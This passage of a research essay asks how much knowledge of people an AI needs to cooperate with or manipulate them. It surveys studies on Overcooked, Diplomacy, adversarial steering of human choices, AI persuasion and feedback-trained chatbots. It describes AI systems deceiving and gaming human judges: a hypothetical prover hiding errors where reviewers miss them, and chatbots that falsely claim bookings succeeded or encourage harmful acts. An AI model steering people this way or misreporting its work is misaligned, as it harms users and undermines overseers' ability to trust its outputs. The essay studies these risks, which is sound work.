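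Equilibrium play protects a player from people it knows nothing about, but it doesn't exploit their habits. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random still only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock. A manipulator is more like a player who notices the habit and wins every round by playing paper.

Partners can also fail to coordinate when neither makes a mistake. Two people who meet in a corridor can pass each other if both step to their own left or both step to their own right. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of these conventions by chance. A partner trained separately has the same one with probability 1/2, and if a task involves ten such independent choices, the two will agree on all of them only once in 1,024 times. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned the cooperative card game Hanabi together and used the hint "red" or "yellow"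 to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand. More skill wouldn't fix the problem, because an agent can't learn from practice with its own copies which convention a stranger will use.

### Two cooks in a kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested how much this matters with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks move around a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the pair 20 points. In some of the five kitchens, the cooks easily get in each other's way, and in one, neither can serve a soup alone.

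The researchers trained one agent by self-play and another in a group of three agents that practiced together. A third practiced with a model of a human player. They built this model by *behavior cloning*, which trains a network to predict what a person will do next in each situation. For each kitchen, they had about 16 games between people. They trained the practice partner on half of these, which is a little over 20 minutes of play at the speed used in their later study with people. They used the other half to train a second model, which stood in for a human in tests.

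The agents trained without human data scored very well when paired with agents of their own kind and much worse with the stand-in. Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one of the three kinds of agent. The agent that had practiced with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant against both the self-play agent (*p* = 0.01) and the group-trained one (*p* < 0.01). In some cases, it and its human partner also outscored pairs of people.

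The comparison with self-play depends somewhat on which games count. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games, many because the players weren't trying to make soup. These players knew their partner was an AI and seemed to be getting in its way to see what it would do. When the researchers included the uncooperative games, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06).

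The agents' behavior suggests why they had trouble. In one kitchen, self-play agents used only the top pot, and waited for the human to serve soup from it while the human was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would go around in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Human players gradually learned these quirks and worked around them. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is why self-play agents did less badly with real people than with the stand-in, which couldn't adapt.

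They considered another explanation for the benefit of human data. The cloned human behaved more randomly than a self-play agent, so it may have helped simply by exposing its partner to more situations, whether or not it resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because the group-trained agent should also have encountered more variety and still did poorly. But they acknowledged that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

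### Diplomacy from scratch

The seven players in Diplomacy, a board game about control of Europe, have conflicting goals, unlike the cooks in Overcooked, who always want the same thing. A player wins by holding 18 of the board's 34 supply centers. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. According to *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), the game's design prevents anyone from winning alone, so players have to form alliances. In the *no-press* version, they can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

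In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders in a turn, so DORA picks a few promising ones for each player, estimates an equilibrium among them, and plays its own part of that equilibrium.

In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players. The humans could play as many practice games against it as they liked beforehand, so they had a chance to probe for weaknesses. DORA won all 13 games as Austria, and its average score over both sides was 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck.

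Bakhtin and colleagues exposed weaknesses in DORA by keeping it fixed and training other programs specifically to beat it. One that treated DORA as a black box won 77% of its games. Another, which started from a copy of DORA's networks, won 90.5%. DORA had beaten experts without knowing anything about them, but the programs that exploited DORA needed access to it, and DORA never adapted to their play.

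In the seven-player game, one agent played against six copies of another. The score is a share of 100%, so an agent that does as well as the others gets about 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier agent trained on human games.

| One copy of | Against six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
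| Agent started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

Bakhtin and colleagues attribute these results to the existence of many incompatible equilibria. For example, two players may both gain by attacking a third, but they have to agree on which of them attacks and which supports. A support order works only if it exactly matches the attack. Each arrangement can be stable among players who all expect it, but a player who expects a different one will repeatedly offer support that nobody uses. In two-player zero-sum games, a player can safely ignore which equilibrium the opponent has learned, but this isn't guaranteed with seven players.

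The two versions of DORA, from separate training runs, had the same design and both learned without human data, yet each did badly among copies of the other. DORA would have had trouble with almost any group whose conventions it hadn't learned, so its poor result against SearchBot probably wasn't due to some peculiarity of human play.

These seven-player results are only indirect evidence about people, because the opponents were programs trained on human games. The results also depended partly on skill, since against six copies of DipNet, a weaker agent trained on human games, DORA scored 22.8%, well above an equal share. DORA didn't try to work out which conventions the other players were using. The experiment shows how a very capable system can fail when it neither knows its partners' conventions nor learns them during play, but not how well it would have done if it could learn them.

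### Staying close to human play

The last agent in the table started with networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play. In the best version, the suggested orders during self-play came from a network that imitated people and was never updated, and the researchers stopped training early. It beat SearchBot easily, so combining a human starting point with self-play worked much better among human-like players than self-play alone.

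*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) builds on a more systematic way to combine the two. An agent first learns a policy τ that imitates human players. It then looks for good moves, but pays a penalty for departing from τ. In its simplest form, with the other players' behavior held fixed, the agent chooses its policy π to maximize

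average score − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π is from τ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The best policy then gives each action *a* a probability proportional to τ(*a*) × exp(*u*(*a*) / λ), where *u*(*a*) is its expected score. Suppose that people support an attack from the north 90% of the time and one from the south 10% of the time. If both have the same expected score, the agent will also choose them 90% and 10% of the time. It prefers the southern attack only if the expected gain is large enough to outweigh the 9 to 1 preference. The imitation policy therefore chooses between conventions that are about equally good, while the search corrects clear mistakes.

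According to the 2022 paper, earlier research had found that a search with this penalty could predict human moves at least as well as pure imitation while playing much more strongly. The approach depends on having enough human games to imitate. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained DipNet on more than 150,000 human games. Carroll's human model for Overcooked used only about eight games per kitchen, but it only had to predict which of six buttons a cook would press.

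### Artificial partners in place of people

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, provide the best counterexample to the idea that a system needs human data to work well with people. They used a tomato version of the soup game and a method called *Fictitious Co-Play*:

1. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, varying only the random numbers that set each network's starting point. Each agent could settle on its own conventions.
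2. They kept three versions of each agent: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. This produced 96 partners with different levels of skill.
3. They froze these partners and trained a new agent with partners drawn at random from the pool. Since the partners couldn't adapt to the new agent, it had to adapt to them.

This agent maximizes its average score over the partners in the pool, whereas a strategy for a zero-sum game is designed for the worst-case opponent. If the pool is varied enough, a human may resemble partners the agent has already trained with.

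The researchers recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with the new agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent (*p* < 0.001 for each comparison), including one trained with a model that imitated human play. People also preferred the new agent as a partner, though only narrowly over the one trained with the imitation model (*p* = 0.047).

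Adding unskilled partners to the agent's training more than doubled the soups it and a human stand-in delivered together, from an average of 4.7 with only fully trained partners to 10.6. People in the study often stood still. An agent that has practiced only with experts rarely meets a partner like that, but the pool included many inept ones. Deliveries also rose as the pool grew, from 8.4 with four original agents to 10.6 with 32, but barely changed with more.

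The comparison with human data was not very demanding, because the cloned human came from half of a set of only five games per kitchen. The result shows that a varied pool of artificial partners can beat a poor human model, but doesn't establish that it would beat a good one. Strouse and colleagues suggest that combining the two might work better still.

### What the designers supplied

Strouse and colleagues trained the agent without human data but used some to develop it. They chose a pool of 32 agents after using the human stand-in, a model of real people's play, to compare pools of different sizes. They also decided in advance that partners would differ in conventions and skill, which is itself a very small amount of knowledge about the population. They acknowledge that selecting partners by hand leaves room for researchers' biases.

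The task itself gave the agent much more information. Its partner could take one of six actions, and both of them scored by serving soup. In the human study, the researchers paid participants ten cents for each dish served, so most of them presumably did share the agent's goal of serving soup. When designers supply the goal, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of inferring someone's goals from behavior hardly arises.

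The method can fail when people want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. Onion soup takes fewer moves, so all the self-play partners learn to make it. The pool includes many ways of making onion soup but no partner that favors tomatoes. If a person who dislikes onions collects only tomatoes, an agent trained with that pool spoils the tomato soup.

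The theorem prover would have even more trouble creating good practice partners. A half-trained cook dawdles and takes wrong turns, as people do in an unfamiliar kitchen. A half-trained prover writes bad proofs, but it doesn't get tired and skim the middle of a long one, or accept a doubtful result because a deadline is near. Without human data, the prover's developers would have to know about these tendencies and build them into its partners, so the prover's model of people would come from the developers.

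### More variety and faster adaptation

Later studies examined what kind of variety helps. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent on different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people paired with this agent scored above the average for people paired with an expert human (*p* = 0.045). The convention found by ordinary self-play best matched human behavior in only half of the situations where conventions mattered.

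In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) added situations that an unknown partner might create to an agent's training. They concluded that most failures in the original game came from unfamiliar positions on the board and had little to do with conventions. This supports the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely. It also makes success in Overcooked weaker evidence that an agent understands its partner, since an agent could do well just by knowing how to make soup from any position. Gessler and colleagues therefore built a new version of the game in which experience of every position isn't enough, and some tasks require partners to agree on a convention while they play.

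Carroll and colleagues had also guessed that agents trained in many kitchens might learn more general habits that suit human partners. In 2025, Jha and colleagues found that self-play across many kitchens did help agents play with people. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues combined varied kitchens with varied partners. They trained self-play agents across many generated kitchens, kept early, middle and late versions, and used these as partners to train a new agent. They also trained the new agent to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does.

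Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play with this agent and five others in two kitchens. The new agent scored significantly higher than all the others, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of them had trained in both. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. On 100 other kitchens with artificial partners, the new agent did well, while the agents trained in a single kitchen failed.

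The prediction task gave the agent a limited model of people, even though its training included no people. The agent predicted people's movements better than chance. The researchers could also read from its internal state an estimate of whether its partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training. With artificial partners, this estimate became more accurate as a game went on, and with people it loosely followed how much experience they said they had. The agent changed its behavior to suit its partner. With a skilled partner, it would put an onion in the nearest pot and leave the partner to add another. With an unskilled one, it would walk to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

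This is the clearest case of a system learning something about individual people without human data, and it did so during play. But the agent predicted skilled people's movements more accurately than unskilled people's, so it may have been predicting what a competent cook would do in that position, which depends mainly on the kitchen. Zhang and colleagues say that it captures broad skill, not a particular partner's detailed intentions.

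Other recent results are similarly encouraging but hard to compare, because researchers use different games and rival agents. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), an agent that infers its partner's strategy scored higher than two alternatives in a study that collected data from 119 people. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) extends the idea to a game where players can't see everything. Its agent predicts its partner's intentions, and the 66 participants scored highest with it and ranked it first more often than any other agent.

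Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, still consider training with a varied pool of partners often too unreliable for play with strangers. They report better results, including with people, when they block off parts of the game during training so that agents meet more kinds of imperfect partner. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) instead builds artificial partners whose limits on perception and movement come from research on human physiology. These partners behave somewhat like real players but vary less, and the paper leaves open whether agents that do best with them will also do best with people. The agents need no recordings of human play, but their training still relies on facts about people from the physiological research.

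### From cooperation to manipulation

A system that can identify within a minute what kind of partner it has, and adjust its behavior, has part of what adaptive steering requires. The training method doesn't limit this ability to helping. In one of Carroll's kitchens, an agent trained with the human model left most of the hard work to the model. The researchers attribute this to poor training, but it shows that a shared score can reward an agent for relying on its partner as well as for helping. The same method might produce an agent that gets its partner to take the longer route, if developers rewarded it for doing so.

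Cooperation is easier than manipulation in some respects. A human cook wants the team to succeed and may learn the agent's habits or step out of its way, so the person's adjustments account for some of the agent's apparent understanding. Someone who suspects manipulation may instead get in its way. The agent's practice partners never had a reason to distrust it, so it would have had no chance to learn how distrust changes people's responses.

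Manipulation also requires a different kind of prediction. Two cooks who both want soup will often make the obvious move, and an agent can learn that move by playing with copies of itself. A manipulator has more use for predictable mistakes. The untrained and half-trained cooks that stood in for unskilled people make their own kinds of mistakes. They get lost in a kitchen, but nobody has shown that they fall for flattery or false urgency.

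A human partner can also change course without the agent predicting anything. When a self-play agent kept colliding with people until they moved aside, it was following a fixed habit that it had formed without them. Under the working definition, this wouldn't count as manipulation, because nothing in its training had selected the habit for its effect on people. If the agent were later rewarded in games with people, training could strengthen the habit because people give way. The agent would then be exploiting how they respond, even if it didn't represent why they move.

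## Experiments on how much knowledge it takes to steer people

In Overcooked, people mostly wanted the same result as their AI partners. Researchers have also built systems to change people's opinions or get them to make choices that don't benefit them. Most of these systems started with some knowledge about people in general, and a few also received information about the individual, so the experiments give some idea of how much each kind of knowledge helps.

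### Fifty rewards and two options

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) describes a task in which a person chooses between two options 100 times. After each choice, she learns whether it earned her a small reward, but not whether the other option would have. A designer decides which options will carry a reward on each trial, and tries to make the person favor one of them, the *target*. Each option must carry a reward on exactly 25 of the 100 trials, so the designer can't just reward the target more often.

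The designer can still control the timing. A reward that the person never finds doesn't influence her, so the other option's rewards should come when she is about to choose the target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she has settled on the target and chooses the other option only one time in ten. If the other option's 25 rewards all fall in that period, she will find an average of 2.5 of them, compared with 12.5 for someone choosing at random.

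Dan and Loewenstein use the term *choice architecture* for designs based on psychological rules of thumb, and *choice engineering* for designs based on mathematical models of how people choose. For example, the rule that first impressions matter most suggests putting the target option's rewards at the beginning and the other option's at the end. An engineer can instead use a model to search for the best of about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible reward schedules.

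They first compared the approaches on simulated people who followed *Q-learning*, a standard rule by which a learner estimates how much reward each option gives and tends to choose the better one. The rule of thumb got these learners to choose the target 55% of the time, and a schedule optimized for Q-learning raised that to 64%. A schedule optimized for CATIE, a model of choice that these learners did not follow, reached 53%, slightly worse than the rule of thumb.

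### An adversary trained on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used the same task to train a system that steers real people. They did this in three steps:

1. They fitted a small neural network to the records of 484 people who had done the task. It learned to predict a person's next choice from her earlier choices and rewards.
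2. They froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a second system, the *adversary*, against it. The adversary decided which options would pay, and scored a point whenever the simulated person chose the target.
3. They tested the adversary on 157 new people. The first network followed each person's choices and passed a summary to the adversary, which used it to set the next rewards.

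The researchers trained many candidate adversaries for up to 900,000 iterations each. Training them directly on people would have been far too slow, whereas a simulated person can answer instantly.

The 157 people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected of people with no preference (*p* < 0.001). The simulated person chose it more often, 76.4% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest this gap may exist because the people who supplied the records differed from those in the test. They also warn that an adversary can push people into situations that rarely occurred in the original records, where the network's predictions may be poor.

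In simulations, the adversary began by steadily rewarding the target option. Once the simulated person had settled on it, the adversary used up the other option's rewards on trials when she was unlikely to choose that option. If she switched away from the target, the adversary increased the target's rewards for a while. One simulated person tended to try the other option once, get nothing and go straight back to the target, so the adversary put a reward on the other option just after she had left it.

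The researchers applied the same method to two other tasks. In one, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The adversary chose when the rare symbols appeared but couldn't change how many there were. It received none of the person's responses, so this was fixed steering. It tended to put the rare symbols late in the task, when people were more likely to press by mistake, but spread them out enough that people didn't become alert to them.

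The last task was a ten-round trust game between a person, who played the investor, and the adversary, which played the trustee. In each round, the investor received 20 units of money and could send some of it to the trustee. The experimenter tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. One version of the adversary learned to earn as much as possible, and another learned to make the two players' earnings equal.

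| Task | People whose records trained the system | People tested | Steering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 484 | 157 | Adaptive | Chose the target 70% of the time, against 50% for no preference |
| Space bar | 770 | 139 | Fixed | Made 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust, highest earnings | 232 | 209 | Adaptive | Adversary earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random |
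| Trust, equal earnings | 232 | 155 | Adaptive | Gap in earnings was significantly smaller than with a random trustee |

The profit-seeking trustee repaid generously at first to win the investor's trust. It then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When an investor sent very little early on, the trustee sometimes returned as much as 75% to encourage a larger investment next time.

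These systems started with only population knowledge. In the adaptive tasks they also received what each person did during the session, but they had no other information about the people in the test. The population knowledge was also very narrow. The networks that represented people had only ten, eight and three internal cells, according to Dezfouli and colleagues' supplement, and couldn't have predicted anything about a person outside the task.

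The adversary learned to steer people without having acted on anyone, but it learned from records of experiments. In the trust game, the researchers had chosen repayments at random and recorded how much people invested afterwards. The records therefore contained layer 2 information, which, by the causal hierarchy theorem, observation alone can't generally supply. A few hundred people's responses to experimenters' interventions were enough to build an actionable model of a small part of their behavior.

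### Psychological rules against fitted models

Dan and Loewenstein also announced an academic competition to test whether rules of thumb or mathematical models steer real people better. Teams could enter a fixed schedule or an adaptive program that set each reward based on the person's earlier choices. The organizers gave teams records from 400 people who had tried various fixed schedules, then tested the entries on 3,521 people through an online marketplace for small jobs.

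The published accounts seem to disagree about which approach won. The organizers' report, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes that choice engineering was the most successful method. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* reports that the most effective schedule used the CATIE model and did better than one based on Q-learning. But Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025) that an adaptive program built on a psychological hunch outperformed every other entry.

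A program called RaCaS was built on the hunch that people like regular patterns and don't want to abandon one they think they have found. The target option gave a reward on every second choice at first, then on every third, fourth and fifth. If the person tried the other option, the pattern stopped, and it resumed only when she committed to the target again. The program mostly released the other option's rewards when the target was also due to give one, or at the very end.

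Two nearly identical versions of RaCaS, tested on 262 people in all, got them to choose the target 69.8% of the time on average. The better version beat the best fixed schedule by 3 to 8 percentage points, with 95% confidence. People who followed the pattern also earned less money. They found about 25 rewards on average, no more than random choice would have yielded, while those who favored neither option strongly found 28.

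The two accounts are compatible if the organizers' conclusion is about fixed schedules, the subject of an earlier preprint on the competition. Even for those, mathematical models had only a small advantage. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the program's designers, says that the team's fixed schedule reached about 64% and didn't differ significantly from the winner. For adaptive steering, RaCaS, which was designed by psychologists, did about as well as Dezfouli's adversary, which used a network fitted to data and wasn't in the competition.

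The hunch also came from watching people respond. While preparing their fixed schedules, RaCaS's designers tried them out on themselves and their colleagues, who kept remarking that they had worked out the logic. The designers realized that the feeling of understanding a pattern might be attractive in itself. They needed far fewer observations than the network did, but they had dealt with people all their lives and their subjects could tell them what they were thinking, advantages that a theorem prover would lack.

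Psychological rules are not always this effective. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies of *nudges*, small changes in how people encounter a choice. The analysis found an average effect close to zero after adjusting for journals' tendency to publish successes. Several influential results in the field have also turned out to be false. A system that learned psychology from the published literature would learn those mistakes too, and they might not become apparent until it tried to influence someone.

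### Fixed and adaptive steering

The competition allows a rough comparison of fixed and adaptive steering on the same task. A good fixed schedule got people to choose the target about 64% of the time, and the best adaptive program about 70%. A fixed plan could therefore have provided about 14 of the 20 points by which adaptive steering beat chance. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, adapting improved a schedule optimized for Q-learning by the same amount, from 64% to 70%.

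Adaptation didn't make up for a bad model, though. An adaptive program trained to steer CATIE learners achieved only 52% when the researchers tried it on Q-learners. It could see every choice the Q-learners made, but it had learned to respond to the choices of CATIE learners.

Each of these adaptive programs had a complete policy before it interacted with a person. RaCaS followed rules its designers had written, and Dezfouli's adversary used what it had learned from the simulated person. The programs could detect when someone had strayed from the target, and they adjusted their next move after each response. But they didn't revise their general model of people, and they couldn't detect during the session that their whole approach was wrong.

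A system with no population knowledge would have to learn how people respond while trying to influence the person in front of it. A hundred choices between two options contain at most 100 bits of information about that person, and most of those choices would be poor experiments if the system didn't know what to test. A system that met many people could combine what it learned from each, which is how the 484 records became useful.

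Fixed steering is more worrying in one respect, because it requires no access to the person's responses. In the space-bar task, the adversary caused about 23% more errors by reordering symbols, without receiving any information about whether people had made mistakes. Preventing a system without population knowledge from seeing how people respond to its output would remove its main way of acquiring that knowledge, but the same restriction won't reliably stop a system that already has it from influencing people.

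### Knowing who someone is

The experiments with rewards measured how much a system gains from watching a person. Studies of persuasion can measure how much it gains from having information about someone before it tries to persuade them.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 people in the United States for 600 short online debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. They randomly assigned each person to debate either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

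The researchers measured the odds that a person would end up agreeing more with her opponent, and compared these with the odds in debates between two people without personal information:

- GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds by 81.2% (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%).
- GPT-4 without it raised them by 21.9%, which wasn't statistically significant (interval −16.2% to 77.3%).
- People with personal information did no better than people without it. The estimate was 15.7% lower, also not significant.

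An 81.2% increase in the odds means an odds ratio of 1.812, so, leaving ties aside, GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time (1.812 / (1 + 1.812)).

That comparison changes both the kind of opponent and the information it has, so isolating the effect of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original article reported a significant difference (*p* = 0.04), but Salvi and colleagues corrected a calculation error in an *Author Correction* (2026), which changed the value to *p* = 0.07. They estimate that personal information raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%. The results are therefore compatible with personal information having no benefit or more than doubling the odds.

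*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three far larger experiments, in which 76,977 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. *Post-training*, meaning further training after a model has learned to predict text, increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better instructions in the prompt increased it by as much as 27%. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that these methods are likely to increase persuasive power more than personalization or making models larger.

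The researchers attribute most of the improvement to the models' ability to quickly find and use facts and claims relevant to the issue. But when they checked 466,769 of the models' claims, they found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A person who changes her mind because of a false claim has not had a fair chance to weigh the question. Whether this is manipulation under the working definition depends partly on whether training rewarded the model for persuasive claims regardless of their truth.

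Much of the apparent disagreement between the two projects disappears after the correction. Salvi and colleagues' main result, that GPT-4 with personal information beat human debaters, still stands. Hackenburg and colleagues compared different ways of making AI persuasive. Both teams could be right if personal information gives a language model a small or moderate advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues had about 85 times as many participants, so their project was much better able to distinguish a modest effect from chance.

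The value of personal information may also depend on how a system uses it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes mixed results and argues that researchers should ask which methods of personalization work, and by how much. In one study in the review, personalization alone could do worse than a simple baseline, but it was very effective when the model used it to decide how to present statistics.

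The six facts in the GPT-4 debates also give only weak knowledge of an individual. Like the traits that GPT-4 inferred from Reddit comments, they help only a persuader that already knows how people with those characteristics tend to react, and they fall short of level 5. The conversation itself came closest to level 5 in these studies, because even a model without personal data could read what the person wrote and answer her objections. The experiments therefore measured what personal data added to a conversation that was already somewhat adaptive, not the full value of knowing an individual well. A system with years of someone's messages might do much better.

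*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a preprint by Hackenburg and others, compares AI with unusually skilled human persuaders. One study included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a separate persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, among them four world champions and eleven continental champions. AI was more persuasive than the debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

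The preprint again points to the quantity of information as an explanation. A champion debater presumably understands audiences very well, but she can't recall and type as many relevant facts in a few minutes. If that accounts for the difference, the AI didn't need a better model of people than the champion's, and may have needed only an adequate one and much faster access to facts. The results are limited to typed conversations, which favor fast writers and prevent canvassers, who normally talk to people on their doorsteps, from using their voices and facial expressions.

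### Having to ask

A persuader who doesn't know what someone thinks can ask. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) tests this with a game called MindGames. (Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to reason about what others believe and want.) A persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular proposal by revealing selected facts. The right facts depend on what the target already knows and which outcomes it cares about. The persuader is given this information at the start in one version of the game and has to ask for it in the other.

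The researchers compared human persuaders with o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model did better than people when persuaders already had the information about the target, but worse when they had to ask for it. Using knowledge of someone's mind to plan is apparently a separate skill from acquiring that knowledge. The target was a program that followed fixed rules, so neither charm nor pressure would have helped. Later language models are much stronger and may have learned to ask for the information they lack.

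A system that doesn't ask questions can still persuade real people, as *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) concludes. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' explanation, since a model that produces a dozen good arguments may hit on one that works without asking which one the person needs. MindGames is harder for such a model because revealing the wrong fact can count against it.

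A system could also practice on imaginary people before it meets real ones. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, tested how well such simulations match real conditions. In some simulations, one language model wrote every character's part and could see everything each one knew. In others, the characters had private information, as people do. The models performed better in the first kind of simulation and struggled in the second. Zhou and colleagues also found limits to what models can learn from the first kind.

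Someone who practiced persuasion by writing both sides of an argument would get a lot of practice at arguing but little at finding out what the other side thinks. The theorem prover would have a further problem, because any people it imagined would behave as it expected. Practice could help it find the best action under its assumptions, but couldn't show that the assumptions were wrong. Dezfouli's adversary also practiced on a simulated person, but that simulation was based on the choices of 484 real people.

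### Steering without population knowledge

None of these experiments tested whether a system without population knowledge could steer real people. Dezfouli's networks were trained using records of hundreds of people, the designers of RaCaS had their own experience, and the language models were trained on an enormous amount of text about human behavior.

The closest test is a simulated side experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues. They tried an adversary trained only on Q-learners on the network that imitated people. It got the network to choose the target 58.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the adversary trained on that network. The general theory of reward learning therefore accounted for 8.1 of the 26.4 points above chance, just under a third of the effect. In the opposite test, the adversary trained to steer people got Q-learners to choose the target only 55.2% of the time.

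A theorem prover that studied the mathematics of learning might come up with something like Q-learning on its own. It could then use the weighted average over possible kinds of makers to look for actions that would influence nearly any reward-seeking learner. The side experiment suggests that such actions exist but are much weaker than actions designed for people. But the adversary faced simulated people, and its designers had already supplied most of what it needed: two options, a reward that people were known to want, and control over when they received it. The prover wouldn't know what its makers find rewarding, except perhaps correct proofs.

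In the trust game, too, a system could work out from game theory alone that an investor who gets money back is likely to invest more, and that a selfish trustee should return nothing in the last round. It couldn't work out how sharply it can cut repayments before people become suspicious, because that depends on how quickly they notice, how much they resent unfairness and whether they give second chances.

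The whole record of investments and repayments in the trust game would fit in about 1.3 kilobytes. The 232 investors made 2,320 investments, and the researchers recorded each investment and repayment for the adversary as one of five levels. The records from the two-option task would take about 12 kilobytes if each trial needs one bit for the choice and one for the reward. The humans in Yudkowsky's story received half a megabyte in their first grid and learned nothing about the senders' psychology from it.

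These numbers are small enough to worry someone filtering the training data of a STEM AI. One table from a psychology experiment, used as an exercise in a statistics textbook, could contain enough information about how people in general behave for the AI to bias their choices in a similar task. The AI would have to recognize what the columns meant, but a textbook would probably label them. The knowledge would be as narrow as the experiment, so a table of choices between two buttons would be little help in predicting how a reviewer reacts to a suspicious proof.

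The persuasion studies suggest a route that might require less knowledge of people. If AI persuades mainly by supplying relevant information quickly, a system with extensive knowledge of reactor design might use a flood of technical arguments, some of them false, to persuade engineers to accept a dangerous reactor. It could produce the arguments from its knowledge of physics and rely on the engineers to trust them. But the language models in these studies could pick out facts that people find relevant and put them into readable prose, and a STEM AI might have to learn to do both. It would learn some of this from ordinary scientific papers, which are full of attempts to convince other scientists.

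## Experiments in which training feedback replaces a model of people

Dezfouli's adversary learned to steer people by training on records that researchers had collected for that purpose. A system can also learn ways of influencing people as a by-product of ordinary training, if people judge its outputs and training favors the outputs they like.

### How training does the probing

The process is a loop:

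1. The system produces many outputs, which vary partly by chance.
2. People reward some of them, or a program that stands in for people does.
3. Training makes outputs like the rewarded ones more likely.
4. The adjusted system produces the next batch.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that human reviewers grade the theorem prover's proofs, some of which contain an error. In one flawed proof out of a thousand, the error is in the middle of a long argument. Reviewers accept 60% of those proofs and 30% of the other flawed ones. If training makes each kind more common in proportion to how often reviewers accept it, the odds that a flawed proof has its error in the middle of a long argument double every round. After ten rounds, the odds have grown by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and about half of the flawed proofs have their error there.

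This is the arithmetic of Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of 2, except that the frequency of a behavior replaces the probability of a hypothesis. Real training methods are messier, but the training loop still amounts to interactive probing, because it acts on the reviewers, records their responses and acts differently next time. Each copy of the prover only writes a proof. It doesn't compare the reviewers' reactions, and it may have no concept of a reader.

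The prover learns to put errors where people miss them. Under the working definitions, this habit is an implicit human model, and using it counts as manipulation even without any planning by the prover. The steering adapts while training continues, and when training stops, the prover keeps whatever policy it has reached.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran this loop on chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with a safety-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. In most settings, the same kind of model also played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In every round, they trained the chatbot toward the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth.

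The chatbot learned something different in each of four settings:

- *Therapy.* Users described a temptation, such as gambling or theft, and gave high ratings for encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them. It told one pharmacist that her plan to sell medication from work was clever.
- *Booking.* The booking tool always failed, and users couldn't see that. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to raise doubts about the trip.
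- *Advice.* Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and rated the conversation higher if they tried it. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- *Politics.* The chatbot learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, including extreme ones.

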